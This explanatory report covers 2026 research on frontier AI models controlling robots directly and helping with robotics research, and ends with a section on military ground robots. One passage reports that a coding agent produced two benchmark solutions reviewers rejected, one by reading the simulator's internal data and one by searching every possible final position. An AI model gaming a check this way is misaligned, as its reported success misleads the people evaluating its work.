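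Much of Astra's overall lead comes from the open-ended group. That group has no task-specific demonstrations, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, so the trained policies had little to learn from. Without that group, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7 to 20.4 percent. Whether this makes the ranking unfair depends on the intended use. The other four groups are more relevant to a factory that can record a few hundred demonstrations of one job, while the open-ended group is most relevant to someone who wants a robot to follow a new instruction right away.

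The comparison has other weaknesses. The model received the task recipe, and nobody reran the trained policies with equivalent text. Chance could move Astra's average by nearly two percentage points either way, so a lead of three points is modest. The scores also don't show whether a failure came from the model or from the harness, which gave the model no depth information and only one kind of movement command. These weaknesses are much less likely to explain the gap between Astra and GPT-5.5, since both had the same text, tools and number of trials.

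### Other models before and after Astra

In July, two months before Astra's release, direct control looked unpromising. Berman and colleagues tested models from several companies on LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Full success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored highest. Newer models often reached and touched the right object but seldom completed the task. In October, a team led by the Chinese company SenseTime tested Astra on LIBERO-Long++, a related benchmark, and it completed more than 97 percent of episodes. Astra had studied demonstrations beforehand, which the July models had not, so comparing the two results exaggerates how much the models themselves had improved.

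Other models soon followed Astra. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models through a single harness on RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark. RoboColiseum's scores include credit for partly finished tasks. The table includes the leaderboard's highest-ranked trained policy. The overall score also covers a fourth track, on robustness.

| Model | Overall | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation |
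|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.3 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.0 | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.9 | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.9 | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 |
| Paimon (trained policy) | 77.5 | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 |

Models from three companies show the same pattern, so the ability isn't unique to OpenAI's models. All four models are good at working out which object to move and where, but they score about 20 points or more below Paimon on manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and holding a pot with two hands. Argon ran with less reasoning than the others because it was too slow at the higher setting. When Huang and colleagues gave Astra instructions for grasping the pot's handles, its grip improved, which suggests that it sometimes recognises an object without working out how to hold it.

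The overall score also doesn't show some differences between the models. With dropped frames, blocked lenses and noisy images, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions fell from 0.96 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1, while Opus 5.5's fell from 0.97 to 0.76. A robot in a dusty workshop might therefore do much better with Opus 5.5, although both models score highly in clean conditions.

### How much depends on the harness

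In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the harness was responsible for Astra's low precision score. They started with the harness Zhang and colleagues had used and changed it in stages, testing each version on 111 episodes that covered all 42 RoboDojo tasks. The scores in this table include partial credit, and each row adds to the version of the harness in the row above.

| Harness | Score | Full success | Cost per episode |
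|---|---|---|---|
| Original, keeps only the last two sets of images | 29.7 | 22.5% | not given |
| Keeps every image from the episode | 34.7 | 27.1% | $3.76 |
| Stops each motion after about 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | 31.0% | $4.94 |
| Reports the actual grip and its force | 39.8 | 33.3% | $5.51 |
| Adds estimated depth | 42.4 | 35.4% | $7.74 |
| Lets the model calculate coordinates in code, with no limit on turns | 50.3 | 43.3% | $12.53 |

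The second change cuts each motion short, because an occasional fault in the path planner could send the arm swinging wildly across the table. In the original harness, the swing finished before the model received any feedback. This change raised the precision score from 9.4 to 25.0, about level with DM0.5. The grip report gives the model the gripper's actual opening, whereas the original harness gave it only the opening it had commanded.

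Depth estimates also helped, even though they came from software that guesses distance from an ordinary photograph and were wrong by tens of centimetres. They got the order of near and far right, which seems to have been enough. In a closely reviewed set of 42 episodes, the number of times the gripper closed on nothing fell from 41 to 16. Wang and colleagues also tried more elaborate additions, including named skills such as "pick" and images marked with suggested grasps, but these did not raise the score. Asking the model for moves relative to the gripper's current position made performance worse, and the arm struck objects almost three times as often.

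Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, so the small differences between rows in the table are uncertain. The last row also combines two changes. The overall rise in success from 22.5 to 43.3 percent is large enough to be meaningful despite the single runs, and it came from changes to the harness alone.

Results conflict on whether demonstrations help. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one worked example of each task in a different layout, and its success rate fell from 22.9 percent to 17.9 percent with an illustrated example and 12.9 percent with a written one. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect. The SenseTime-led team used demonstrations to raise Astra's success rate on RoboDojo from 15.6 to 29.7 percent.

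The likely reason is that the SenseTime-led team let Astra prepare before testing began. Astra could study the training demonstrations for a task and write itself a package of notes, reference movements, pictures and short programs, which it then consulted in every episode. This is more like studying for an exam than looking at one solved problem. The preparation helped less on unfamiliar work, and Astra did worst on the open-ended tasks, for which it had no demonstrations to study. The 82 percent that the team eventually reached with this preparation and extra steps is therefore a poor guide to how Astra would perform on tasks with no recorded demonstrations.

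### On real robots

Simulated failures cost nothing, so the model can try again and again. For its tests on real machines, the SenseTime-led team replaced the step limit with a time limit, normally an hour per trial, and kept an operator by the emergency stop. Astra had no demonstrations, only instructions that people had written about each robot's cameras, joint limits and safety rules, sometimes with hints on where to grasp. It controlled eight different set-ups, from single arms to a humanoid, and its success depended on the task far more than on the machine:

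| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one of the arms) | 2 of 4 |
| Finding its way and searching (one wheeled robot) | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three set-ups) | 0 of 11 |

These are small samples: even eleven failed insertions are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24 percent.

Astra also moved its cameras to get a better view. When one arm held a flower over a vase, the petals and gripper blocked that arm's view of the opening. Astra moved the other arm until its wrist camera could see into the vase, then put the flower in. With only one arm, it could not get that view and dropped the flower beside the vase. Trained policies seldom learn to do this, because a person teleoperating a robot usually looks at the scene directly and doesn't need to move the robot's cameras. The model in the simulated tests by Zhang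 and colleagues behaved similarly, but it did not discover this itself, because the prompt had suggested using an idle wrist camera.

Other groups had less success. Zhang and colleagues kept records of 33 real trials, a selected sample, from the campaign that they halted for safety. Astra completed the whole task in only one of these trials, which involved stacking bowls. The 12 tasks included inserting a charger and standing bottles upright, which are much harder than moving a rigid object. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 40 percent success on real robots without demonstrations. Simple pick-and-place was reliable, but some tasks that required exact alignment failed every time.

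*VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on a real two-armed robot, using the easiest and hardest of the paper's unfamiliar tasks. Astra put a square on a peg in one of five attempts with demonstrations and one of five without, and it never sorted a set of items into their containers. Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but the descriptions of Astra's behavior agree with the larger studies. Astra always identified the right objects, and when it knocked the peg out of place, it detected the change and reached further. It struggled to choose a good grasp and to judge heights well enough to avoid collisions.

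GPT-6 Astra scored 19.6 percent on 16 two-armed tasks that the robotics company XDOF ran on real robots, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 41.2 percent. Real-world skill is therefore still rising quickly from one version to the next, though it started at a level where most attempts failed.

### Humanoids and other robots that move around

A legged robot falls over if its controller responds too slowly, so models need help with balance. In the July tests by Berman and colleagues, no model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up, even though the simulation paused until the model responded. With a ready-made walking controller, the model only has to choose where to go, and the difficulty becomes keeping track of the robot's location. Berman and colleagues asked models to walk a real four-legged robot once round an office corridor, and all of them failed. One model detected its target's reflection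 in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until somebody stopped it.

By autumn, models could do more with the same kind of help. The SenseTime-led team had Astra command a real humanoid robot through its built-in walking and arm controllers. The robot turned, approached and stopped correctly in all three trials, and picked up and dropped an object in two of three.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 25 November 2026, provides the broadest comparison. Models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. The company then tested it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This test is less restrictive than RoboDojo's because the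 models could write programs as well as choose movements.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and fully succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, with 43 full successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7, with 41. The best model was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. All the models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode.

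The models did far worse at household chores. Across 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. A program written during piano practice can work again with a new tune because the keys are always in the same places, but a heap of clothes can take any shape. To load a plate, the robot has to fit it between the prongs of the rack without letting it slip.

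### Speed and cost

Direct control is slow. Huang and colleagues timed Astra on ten simple simulated tasks, most of which involved picking up an object of a given colour, size or type. It succeeded nine times but needed an average of 32.5 minutes and 17 decisions per task, or nearly two minutes per decision. By comparison, a warehouse picking arm takes about six seconds per item.

Feedback on errors reduces the delay. When Huang and colleagues stopped telling Astra how far each motion had missed its target, it kept repeating moves without correcting them, so its average time rose to 58 minutes. Letting it set joint angles directly cut the time to 20 minutes but lost one success in ten. Even 20 minutes is far too slow for most paid work.

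Among the longer tasks, a single RoboDojo episode took more than three hours on average under the SenseTime-led team's extended step limit. On LIBERO-Long++, where Astra almost never failed, an episode took nearly an hour and about a million tokens. The team's rule of thumb is one dollar per million tokens, because the model processes again most of the text and images it has already seen, and OpenAI charges less for that repeated input.

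Costs rise quickly when the model has to process many images. Wang and colleagues estimate that their best harness cost at least $12.53 per episode. With 43 percent success, that is roughly $29 per completed task, compared with about $14 for the simplest version they priced, which succeeded less often. A price of $29 is too high for stacking blocks, but it may be acceptable for a rare job at a remote site or for producing a recording that can train a cheaper policy.

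### Insertion, moving objects and two arms

Insertion tasks fail most consistently. Besides the failures with tubes and plugs, Astra missed the socket when it tried to charge a phone and connect an Ethernet cable in simulations by Huang and colleagues. A gripper can still pick up a block with a 1 cm error that would make a plug miss its socket. The gripper also often blocks the view of the socket just as the plug is about to go in.

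Part of the difficulty is finding exact positions. When Wang and colleagues let Astra write code, it used the known positions of the cameras to turn points in the images into coordinates. On one layout of the tube task, its gripper went to within 1.2 mm of the position it had calculated, and it placed all three tubes, whereas it had left that layout unfinished without code. So Astra can insert tubes when it can calculate positions, although its average precision score was still only 29 out of 100.

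Turning an object while moving it is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues designed simulated tasks with simple instructions but strict requirements for the object's tilt and path, and Astra completed 11.1 percent of them. Controlling hands with fingers is even harder. When Huang and colleagues had Astra stack bowls by setting 20 finger joints on each hand, it never got a stable grip.

Objects that move during the attempt cause different errors. Zhang and colleagues describe an episode in which Astra reached for an item on a conveyor belt after it had gone past. Astra scored 4 out of 100 on that task but 62 on another conveyor task, so motion alone does not explain the low score. Both scores overstate how well the model would do on a real belt, because RoboDojo's step limit does not count thinking time. On a real belt moving at 10 cm a second, an object would travel 12 metres during a two-minute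 decision.

Astra can move both arms at once, but it often fails to divide a job between them. In the mahjong task, one arm cannot both turn the tile over and set it down correctly, so it has to pass the tile to the other. Astra kept trying with one arm. After Wang and colleagues showed it a demonstration, it copied the handover, but then knocked over the row of tiles with the final push and scored zero. Wang and colleagues' best harness scored below 50 on 21 tasks. They attributed eight of these low scores to plans that didn't suit the arm, six to collisions and six to slipping grasps, with some tasks counted more than once.

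Some failures persist because the model misreads the result. The SenseTime-led team saw Astra conclude that a mug was hanging because its handle overlapped a peg in the head camera's picture, although the peg had not gone through the handle. In another episode, Astra had put away a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones, but pulled the headphones off their stand when it went back to adjust one earcup. More time helps only if the mistake can be undone. When Astra tipped over a cup and spilled the liquid, it set the cup upright and went on pouring, but could no longer complete the task.

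### Why one generation made such a difference

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra used the same RoboDojo harness, yet their success rates differ by a factor of about 25. GPT-5.5 seems to have lacked something more basic than reliability at each step. It scored just 1.13 out of 100 even with partial credit, so it rarely got part of the way through a task. Reliability alone could produce a gap this large because errors compound. In a 20-step task, a rise from about 79 to 93 percent success per step would be enough.

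The best-supported explanation is that newer models are better at working out where things are from images. When Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with written descriptions of the scene, older Claude models did better and newer ones did slightly worse. The older models had therefore been getting little precise information from the images. A tool that let Claude Mythos Preview place a cursor on the image and read off the object and its distance raised the model's score from 6 to 32 percent on ten tasks. Depth information and calculated coordinates also helped Astra, which suggests that locating objects is still a weakness.

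Newer models also make better use of an episode's history. In the July tests, removing most of that history did little harm to most models and helped some. Astra scored higher when it kept every image, and when Huang and colleagues removed its record of past decisions, it succeeded on two of four layouts instead of all four. The comparison is loose, since the tasks and harnesses differ.

Berman and colleagues found that longer reasoning made little difference for most models. Wang and colleagues found that Astra did better at medium reasoning effort than at low, mainly on precision, but gained nothing overall from high effort.

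None of this shows what changed in training. Astra's training data may have included more three-dimensional scenes, simulated robots or recordings of real robots. Its training in computer use may also have carried over to robot control, since choosing where to click on a screen resembles choosing where to put a gripper. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that the training data included material related to the benchmark, although RoboDojo appeared only two months before Astra's release, which left little time to include such material.

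An inexpensive way to narrow down the explanations would be to give GPT-5.5 the exact coordinates of every object and run the 42 tasks again. If its success rate rose to near Astra's, better vision would explain most of the difference. If it stayed close to zero, the difference must come from how the model plans and corrects its movements.

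## How AI speeds up robotics research

A general-purpose model is slow at steering a robot, but before the robot moves, it can write the control program, build the simulation for training a policy, label recordings and design the training. It can also supervise a faster policy and correct its proposed movements. The model's slowness and price matter much less when it does a job once per project instead of once per movement.

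### Programming a robot dog and a drone

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much an AI model helps people program an unfamiliar robot. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own steering program, and finally with no human steering. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's model, and the other could not.

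The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. Online advice was plentiful but partly wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunch. The team without Claude was faster at writing its steering program and at tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Neither team's robot brought the ball back on its own.

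In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 working alone failed even to connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test in *Project Fetch* with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete all four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without. It needed about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

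The model was therefore 19 times as fast as the faster team, but that team consisted of beginners, and an experienced roboticist would have narrowed the gap. There were also only three trials. Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It walked the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but couldn't control it well enough to get it there. People steering the robot by hand had learned to fetch the ball with practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it. The manufacturer's software handled the robot's balance and leg movements throughout, so the experiment measured how fast a model can set up and program a finished robot, not whether it can design low-level control.

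In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, models had to program a small drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, split the job into five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. It ran 15 models from three developers on simulated versions of these tasks. The standard to match was a set of programs that Andon Labs staff had written with the help of coding agents.

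The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat that standard on every part except the map, where it reached about 47 percent of the standard. On a real drone, the bad map ruined the rest of the flight, and Fable 5 steered toward a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. When the person was already in view, it followed them more closely than the human-built program did. These results come from one office, with slow flight and few people. They are also the best of ten runs, and on average Fable 5 reached the standard on only three parts. Models' average results have trailed their best ones by about six months.

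Anthropic expects the whole task to become feasible suddenly, once a model can build the map. That is plausible, because an outsider who saw only full missions would see every attempt fail until a model could do the last part. But a model that does each part well only some of the time will still fail most missions.

### Writing and debugging control programs

A coding agent can improve a robot's program much as it fixes other software. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) gave simulated robot tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's standard software for coding agents. The agent read the simulator's documentation, wrote a script to move the arm, ran it, looked at what had gone wrong and revised the script. It solved 84.9 percent of the tasks on the LIBERO benchmark, 85.7 percent on ManiSkill3 and 96 percent on MetaWorld.

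These figures can't be compared directly with a policy's success rate. The agent could keep trying until it found a script that worked, which took an average of 2 to 26 attempts, depending on the type of task. With a limit of ten attempts, its LIBERO score was 70.6 percent. The simulator also gave the agent the exact position of every object. Even with those positions, the agent never inserted a peg, so errors in locating objects can't be the only reason that models fail at insertion.

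Each working script produces a recording that can train a vision-language-action model, so the scripts are useful even if nobody runs them on a real robot. The 70 ManiSkill3 trials cost about $150, or roughly $2.50 per success. Somebody still has to check the scripts. Tsui and colleagues rejected two MetaWorld solutions, one because it read the simulator's internal data and the other because it searched through every possible final position.

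An agent that keeps nothing from earlier tasks will repeat its mistakes. ASPIRE, which NVIDIA released as open source in October 2026, saves every successful correction as code that the model can reuse on later tasks.

### Simulations, labels and rewards

An engineer simulating a real room has to recreate its shape, place the objects, and give each one a weight, a surface and any working hinges. General-purpose models can now do much of this. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a report on the robotics industry from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅), describes GPT-6 Astra turning a few photographs of a laboratory into a simulated copy. For *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the SenseTime-led team built a simulated one-bedroom flat from a floor plan and public 3D models. Coding agents furnished it with everyday items at their real size while people checked the results.

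Photographs don't show how stiff a drawer is or how slippery a wet plate is. If the simulated drawer slides too easily, a policy will seem to have a skill it lacks. The SenseTime-led team notes that simulation has predicted real results for short tabletop tasks but not yet for long household chores. AI can supply many more simulated rooms for practice, but engineers still have to measure real objects and test the policy on a real robot.

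Labelling is easier to automate, because a general-purpose model can watch a recording and describe what happens and when. NVIDIA calculated that labelling one hour of robot video with Astra at its highest reasoning setting costs about $88.50. At that price, labelling the 50,000 hours of human video that Ma and colleagues collected would cost about $4.4 million. At one Chinese robotics company, the main saving is time. A chief scientist there told an interviewer that Astra labels better than people do, around the clock, at about the same cost.

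Rewards are hard to get right. In reinforcement learning, a *reward* is a formula that scores what the robot does, and training adjusts the robot's policy to raise that score. Suppose an engineer wants a robot hand to spin a pen and rewards only the speed of the spin. The hand may learn to flick the pen into the air, where it spins fast but then falls to the floor. The engineer then adds a penalty for dropping the pen and trains the policy again, and may have to repeat this process many times.

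A model can run that cycle by itself. Huxiu reports that after a single instruction from a student at a university in Ningbo, Astra worked alone in a simulator for a day and a half and trained a policy that spins a pen. Huxiu gives no success rate and doesn't mention a test on a real robot hand, so its report is weak evidence that the policy works well. Even so, the result is a marked change from 2025, when Anthropic found that Claude couldn't yet train a controller for a four-legged robot without help. The pen-spinning policy also runs without Astra, so Astra's slowness doesn't affect it.

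### Checking a policy's proposed actions

The same industry report credits Astra with raising a robot policy's success rate from 5.83 to 25.83 percent by vetting its actions. The figures come from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, which compared several ways of combining Astra with π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, on simulated RoboDojo tasks:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Astra's tokens (millions) |
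|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | none |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out | 5.83% | 0.4 |
| Astra controls the arms directly | 15.56% | 2.6 |
| Astra reviews every action π0.5 proposes | 23.61% | 7.7 |
| Astra reviews four actions at a time | 25.83% | 2.8 |
| Astra studies demonstrations first, then reviews two actions at a time | 54.17% | 19.3 |

In the review arrangements, π0.5 proposes movements and software converts them into gripper positions, which Astra can interpret more easily than joint angles. Astra then accepts, changes or rejects each movement before the arm makes it. Reviewing four consecutive movements at once used far fewer tokens than reviewing them one at a time and did not lower the success rate. Huxiu incorrectly describes the four movements as alternative candidates.

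The improvement looks larger than it is because the starting figure of 5.83 percent comes from the setup in which Astra only set subgoals, which did slightly worse than π0.5 alone. With vetting, the result was 19 percentage points higher than for π0.5 alone and 10 points higher than for Astra alone. That is still a large gain, and it shows that Astra's judgement helps much more during a movement than before it.

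Astra's ability to change an action, rather than only choose one, is important. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a world model, which predicts the results of actions, could only choose among eight proposals from a robot policy. Success rose from 65 to 77 percent on familiar tasks but stayed near zero with new objects or motions, because none of the eight proposals was good. *Embo-Harness* (2026) compared two roles for a general-purpose model and got the best results when the model refined each proposed action. When the model could instead choose whether to act or hand over to the policy, it handed over most of the work, even when the policy was unreliable, and success fell.

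In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of handing control to a trained policy. EBench is a simulated benchmark of 26 household, shop and factory tasks for a two-armed robot on wheels. Astra could move the robot itself or let a trained policy take over for up to ten seconds at a time.

| Trained policy | Policy alone | Astra alone | Together | Cost per success together |
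|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41.4% | 46.7% | 53.0% | $4.99 |
| InternW0-Δ, a world-action model | 49.2% | 46.7% | 56.0% | $5.49 |

Both pairs did better than either member alone, and Astra's cost per success fell from $16.82 to about $5. But the best trained policy on the benchmark scored 55.3 percent without Astra, so the 56.0 percent is effectively a tie. The clearest benefit was on tasks where Astra identified the goal but couldn't carry it out. Its success rate at loading a dishwasher rose from 5 percent alone to 60 percent with π0.5 and 75 percent with InternW0-Δ.

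Yao and colleagues traced the remaining losses to poor coordination between Astra and the policies. Astra gave the policies about two thirds of the movement, regardless of how well they did the task. It couldn't pass on a subgoal such as "close the door", because the policy always received the instruction for the whole task. When Astra took back control, it often left out the command to keep the hand closed around an object. On the tasks that needed the most precision, both pairs did worse than the policies alone. Better coordination would not be enough to fix this, because even picking the best of Astra and the two policies for each of these tasks would give a success rate of only 30 percent.

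### OpenAI dissolves its robotics team

OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team in November 2026. According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), the robotics researchers joined the company's main research group, and the hardware and applied robotics staff joined its product division. Chief executive Sam Altman had announced the team, with 19 job openings, 166 days earlier (宋, 2026, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*).

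OpenAI had closed a robotics programme once before, in 2020, because robot data was scarce and the company saw a faster route to general intelligence. Shao dates the restart to 2024, while The Decoder dates it to January 2025.

OpenAI told Shao that the latest change was meant to speed up its work on robots. At the start of 2026, its researchers expected to make progress through video models such as Sora, which have to learn something about how objects move. Then general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, turned out to work on robots directly, so the company moved its roboticists to the teams that build those models. It says it is still developing a humanoid, which Altman hopes to show in public in 2027.

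Money may also have influenced the decision, because OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, is preparing for a possible stock market listing and has closed other projects, including Sora. Both explanations fit the facts. The decision shows that OpenAI expects general-purpose models to control robots well. The company may have seen stronger models than the public has, but its expectation could still be wrong.

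### Whether robots still need specialised models

Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI seems to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, controlling a robot is one more use of general intelligence, like writing code or drafting contracts. NVIDIA's tests on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, support this view. An agent running Astra succeeded 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for specialised models. According to 宋, the 74.8 percent result depended on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, but Astra still reached 66.3 percent when it generated the actions directly.

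In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) gives a different argument for general-purpose models, which is that they could spread quickly. Engineers now fit a specialised model to each type of robot, which takes a lot of work. A general-purpose model in a data centre could use any robot with an internet connection, and every improvement to the model would reach all those robots at once. Isola accepted in September that robots controlled this way still performed far worse than those with dedicated systems.

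Sceptics point first to speed. Huxiu cites an NVIDIA measurement that Astra takes 18.56 seconds to make each decision, roughly 40 to 60 times as long as π0.7 takes between corrections. A BMW production line gives a robot 37 seconds to load each part, enough time for only one such decision. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, adds that a factory can't accept a robot that depends on a distant data centre, because the connection may be slow or fail. The robot's own computer has to run the control loop and the safety rules.

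The objection about touch has weakened, because touch doesn't seem to require a specialised model in every case. Researchers at Tsinghua University turned signals from a gripper's touch sensors into pictures and gave them to Astra with camera images and a few demonstrations. Astra's average success rate on a benchmark of touch tasks rose from 76.3 to 93.8 percent, and its success rate at pulling out a key rose from 30 to 90 percent. However, Astra responds too slowly for tasks that need an immediate reaction, such as tightening a hand's grip when a glass slips.

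Data may protect specialised companies for longer. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, argues that firms with robots on factory floors collect data about those sites that general datasets can't reproduce. Investors and rivals also still back specialised models. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 during the months that OpenAI's team existed, and Figure planned to train its robot models on up to 100,000 graphics processors.

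A robot needs a fast controller on board, but it doesn't follow that a specialist company has to make it. Astra's pen-spinning policy was a small, fast network that a general-purpose model had trained. If that approach works reliably on real robots, robotics could become an application of general intelligence, even if every robot still carries a specialised model. For now, the results from EBench and RoboDojo favour using a general-purpose model to choose and correct what the robot does, and a trained policy to control its movements.

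### What faster software research cannot shorten

Faster programming speeds up only part of a robotics project. If software takes up a share *s* of the schedule and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose a new robot takes 100 weeks to develop, 60 of them for software. If AI speeds up the software work 19 times, as in Project Fetch, those 60 weeks shrink to about three, and the project takes 43 weeks. Even if the software work took no time, the project would still need 40 weeks.

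| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Training in simulation | Building rooms, setting rewards, fixing code | Computing, and measuring real objects |
| Testing on real robots | Planning trials and reading the logs | The trials themselves, resets and repairs |
| Wear testing | Predicting which part will fail first | Hours of use |
| Parts supply | Redesigning around a scarce part | Suppliers' capacity and delivery |
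| Building a factory | Layout, schedules and paperwork | Construction, installing machines, training staff |

Trials on real robots are slow and can fail in ways that simulated trials don't. When the SenseTime-led team had a wheeled robot collect flowers, both runs ended because the robot's torso overheated. On a humanoid, a single handling trial took more than an hour, and Astra spent about 90 percent of that time thinking. Faster models would shorten such trials but wouldn't prevent overheating.

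More robots can shorten some tests. Showing a success rate of 99.9 percent takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt lasts ten minutes, one robot needs three weeks and ten robots need about two days. Wear tests are harder to shorten this way, because a gearbox that should last 20,000 hours has to run for more than two years to show that it does. Running twenty gearboxes for 1,000 hours each gives the same total, but it won't reveal a bearing that fails after 15,000 hours. Engineers can age parts faster under heavier loads, but only if they already know how load affects wear, which they learn from parts that have worn out.

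The supply of parts also limits how many robots can be built. If each humanoid needs 30 gearboxes and the only suitable supplier makes 9,000 a month, nobody can build more than 300 humanoids a month, however good the software is. A new gearbox factory would raise the limit, but it would need a building, precision machines and people to run them. Anthropic similarly distinguishes controlling existing hardware from designing and building new hardware.

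These delays apply to new machines. Robots already at work have been built and tested, so a better model could improve them as soon as their owners connect it. This is why Isola expects robotic abilities to spread faster than most forecasts assumed. Their hardware limits how much they can improve. Amazon's shelf-carrying robots, for example, have no arm, so no software update would let them pick up a parcel.

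## Military robots in use and under test

Most of the ground robots in the war in Ukraine carry things. A soldier usually steers each of these *uncrewed ground vehicles* (UGVs) by video from several kilometres away. Armies are also testing machines that drive themselves or search for targets, and have ordered a few of them. A claim about a military robot is easier to judge if you know how much the machine does alone and whether an army has bought it, is testing it or has only put it on show.

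### Levels of autonomy

A vehicle can be uncrewed without being autonomous. An autonomous vehicle carries the sensors, computers and software to find its own way across terrain, as Byron Boots, who runs the Seattle company Overland AI, explained in DefenseScoop's *Overland AI lands Pentagon contract to produce autonomous ground vehicles*. Weapons also raise the question of who chooses the target.

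| Level | What the person does | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely driven | Steers by video | Little beyond relaying commands | Most Ukrainian supply robots |
| Self-navigating | Sets a destination and can take over | Finds a route and drives it | Overland AI's vehicles for the US Marine Corps |
| Selects targets, with approval | Accepts or refuses each engagement | Searches, detects and tracks | Four US test vehicles in October 2026 |
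| Selects targets, without approval | Switches the system on and sets limits | Chooses a target and fires | The Phalanx gun that defends ships, in automatic mode |

One machine can have different levels of autonomy for different jobs. A vehicle may drive itself while a person controls its gun, or a person may drive while software keeps the gun pointed at a moving target. Headlines may call either vehicle "autonomous".

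The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive permits such weapons but requires designs that allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use.

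### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukrainian units recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 19,969 in July, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). The ministry's *Robots at work* (2026) reports more than 25,000 missions in August and a running total of about 112,000 by early September. UNN's *Более 200 тысяч миссий за 11 месяцев* (2026) gives a record 31,769 missions for November and 203,019 for the first 11 months of the year, so September and October must have averaged just under 30,000 each. Use was still growing in the autumn, but much more slowly than in the summer.

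The counts come from Delta, the software that Ukrainian forces use to plan and track missions. Units earn points for verified missions and can exchange the points for equipment, so they have a reason to log every trip. Some of the growth may therefore come from better record-keeping, but a fourfold rise in ten months is too large for that to be the main cause.

Nearly all of this work is transport. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations and 2 percent are combat, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. The TERMIT, a common model, carries up to 300 kg, so 300 tons would take about 1,000 full loads. Robots have taken over the last stretch of the supply route, where aerial drones make it too dangerous to send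 a truck or a person on foot.

Evacuation missions are longer and harder. In March 2026 a robot travelled about 12 km each way near Pokrovsk to collect a wounded soldier. The trip took 12 hours. A drone struck the robot and its operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. In another case Bidochko describes, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots were lost on the way to the soldier, and the seventh brought the soldier back.

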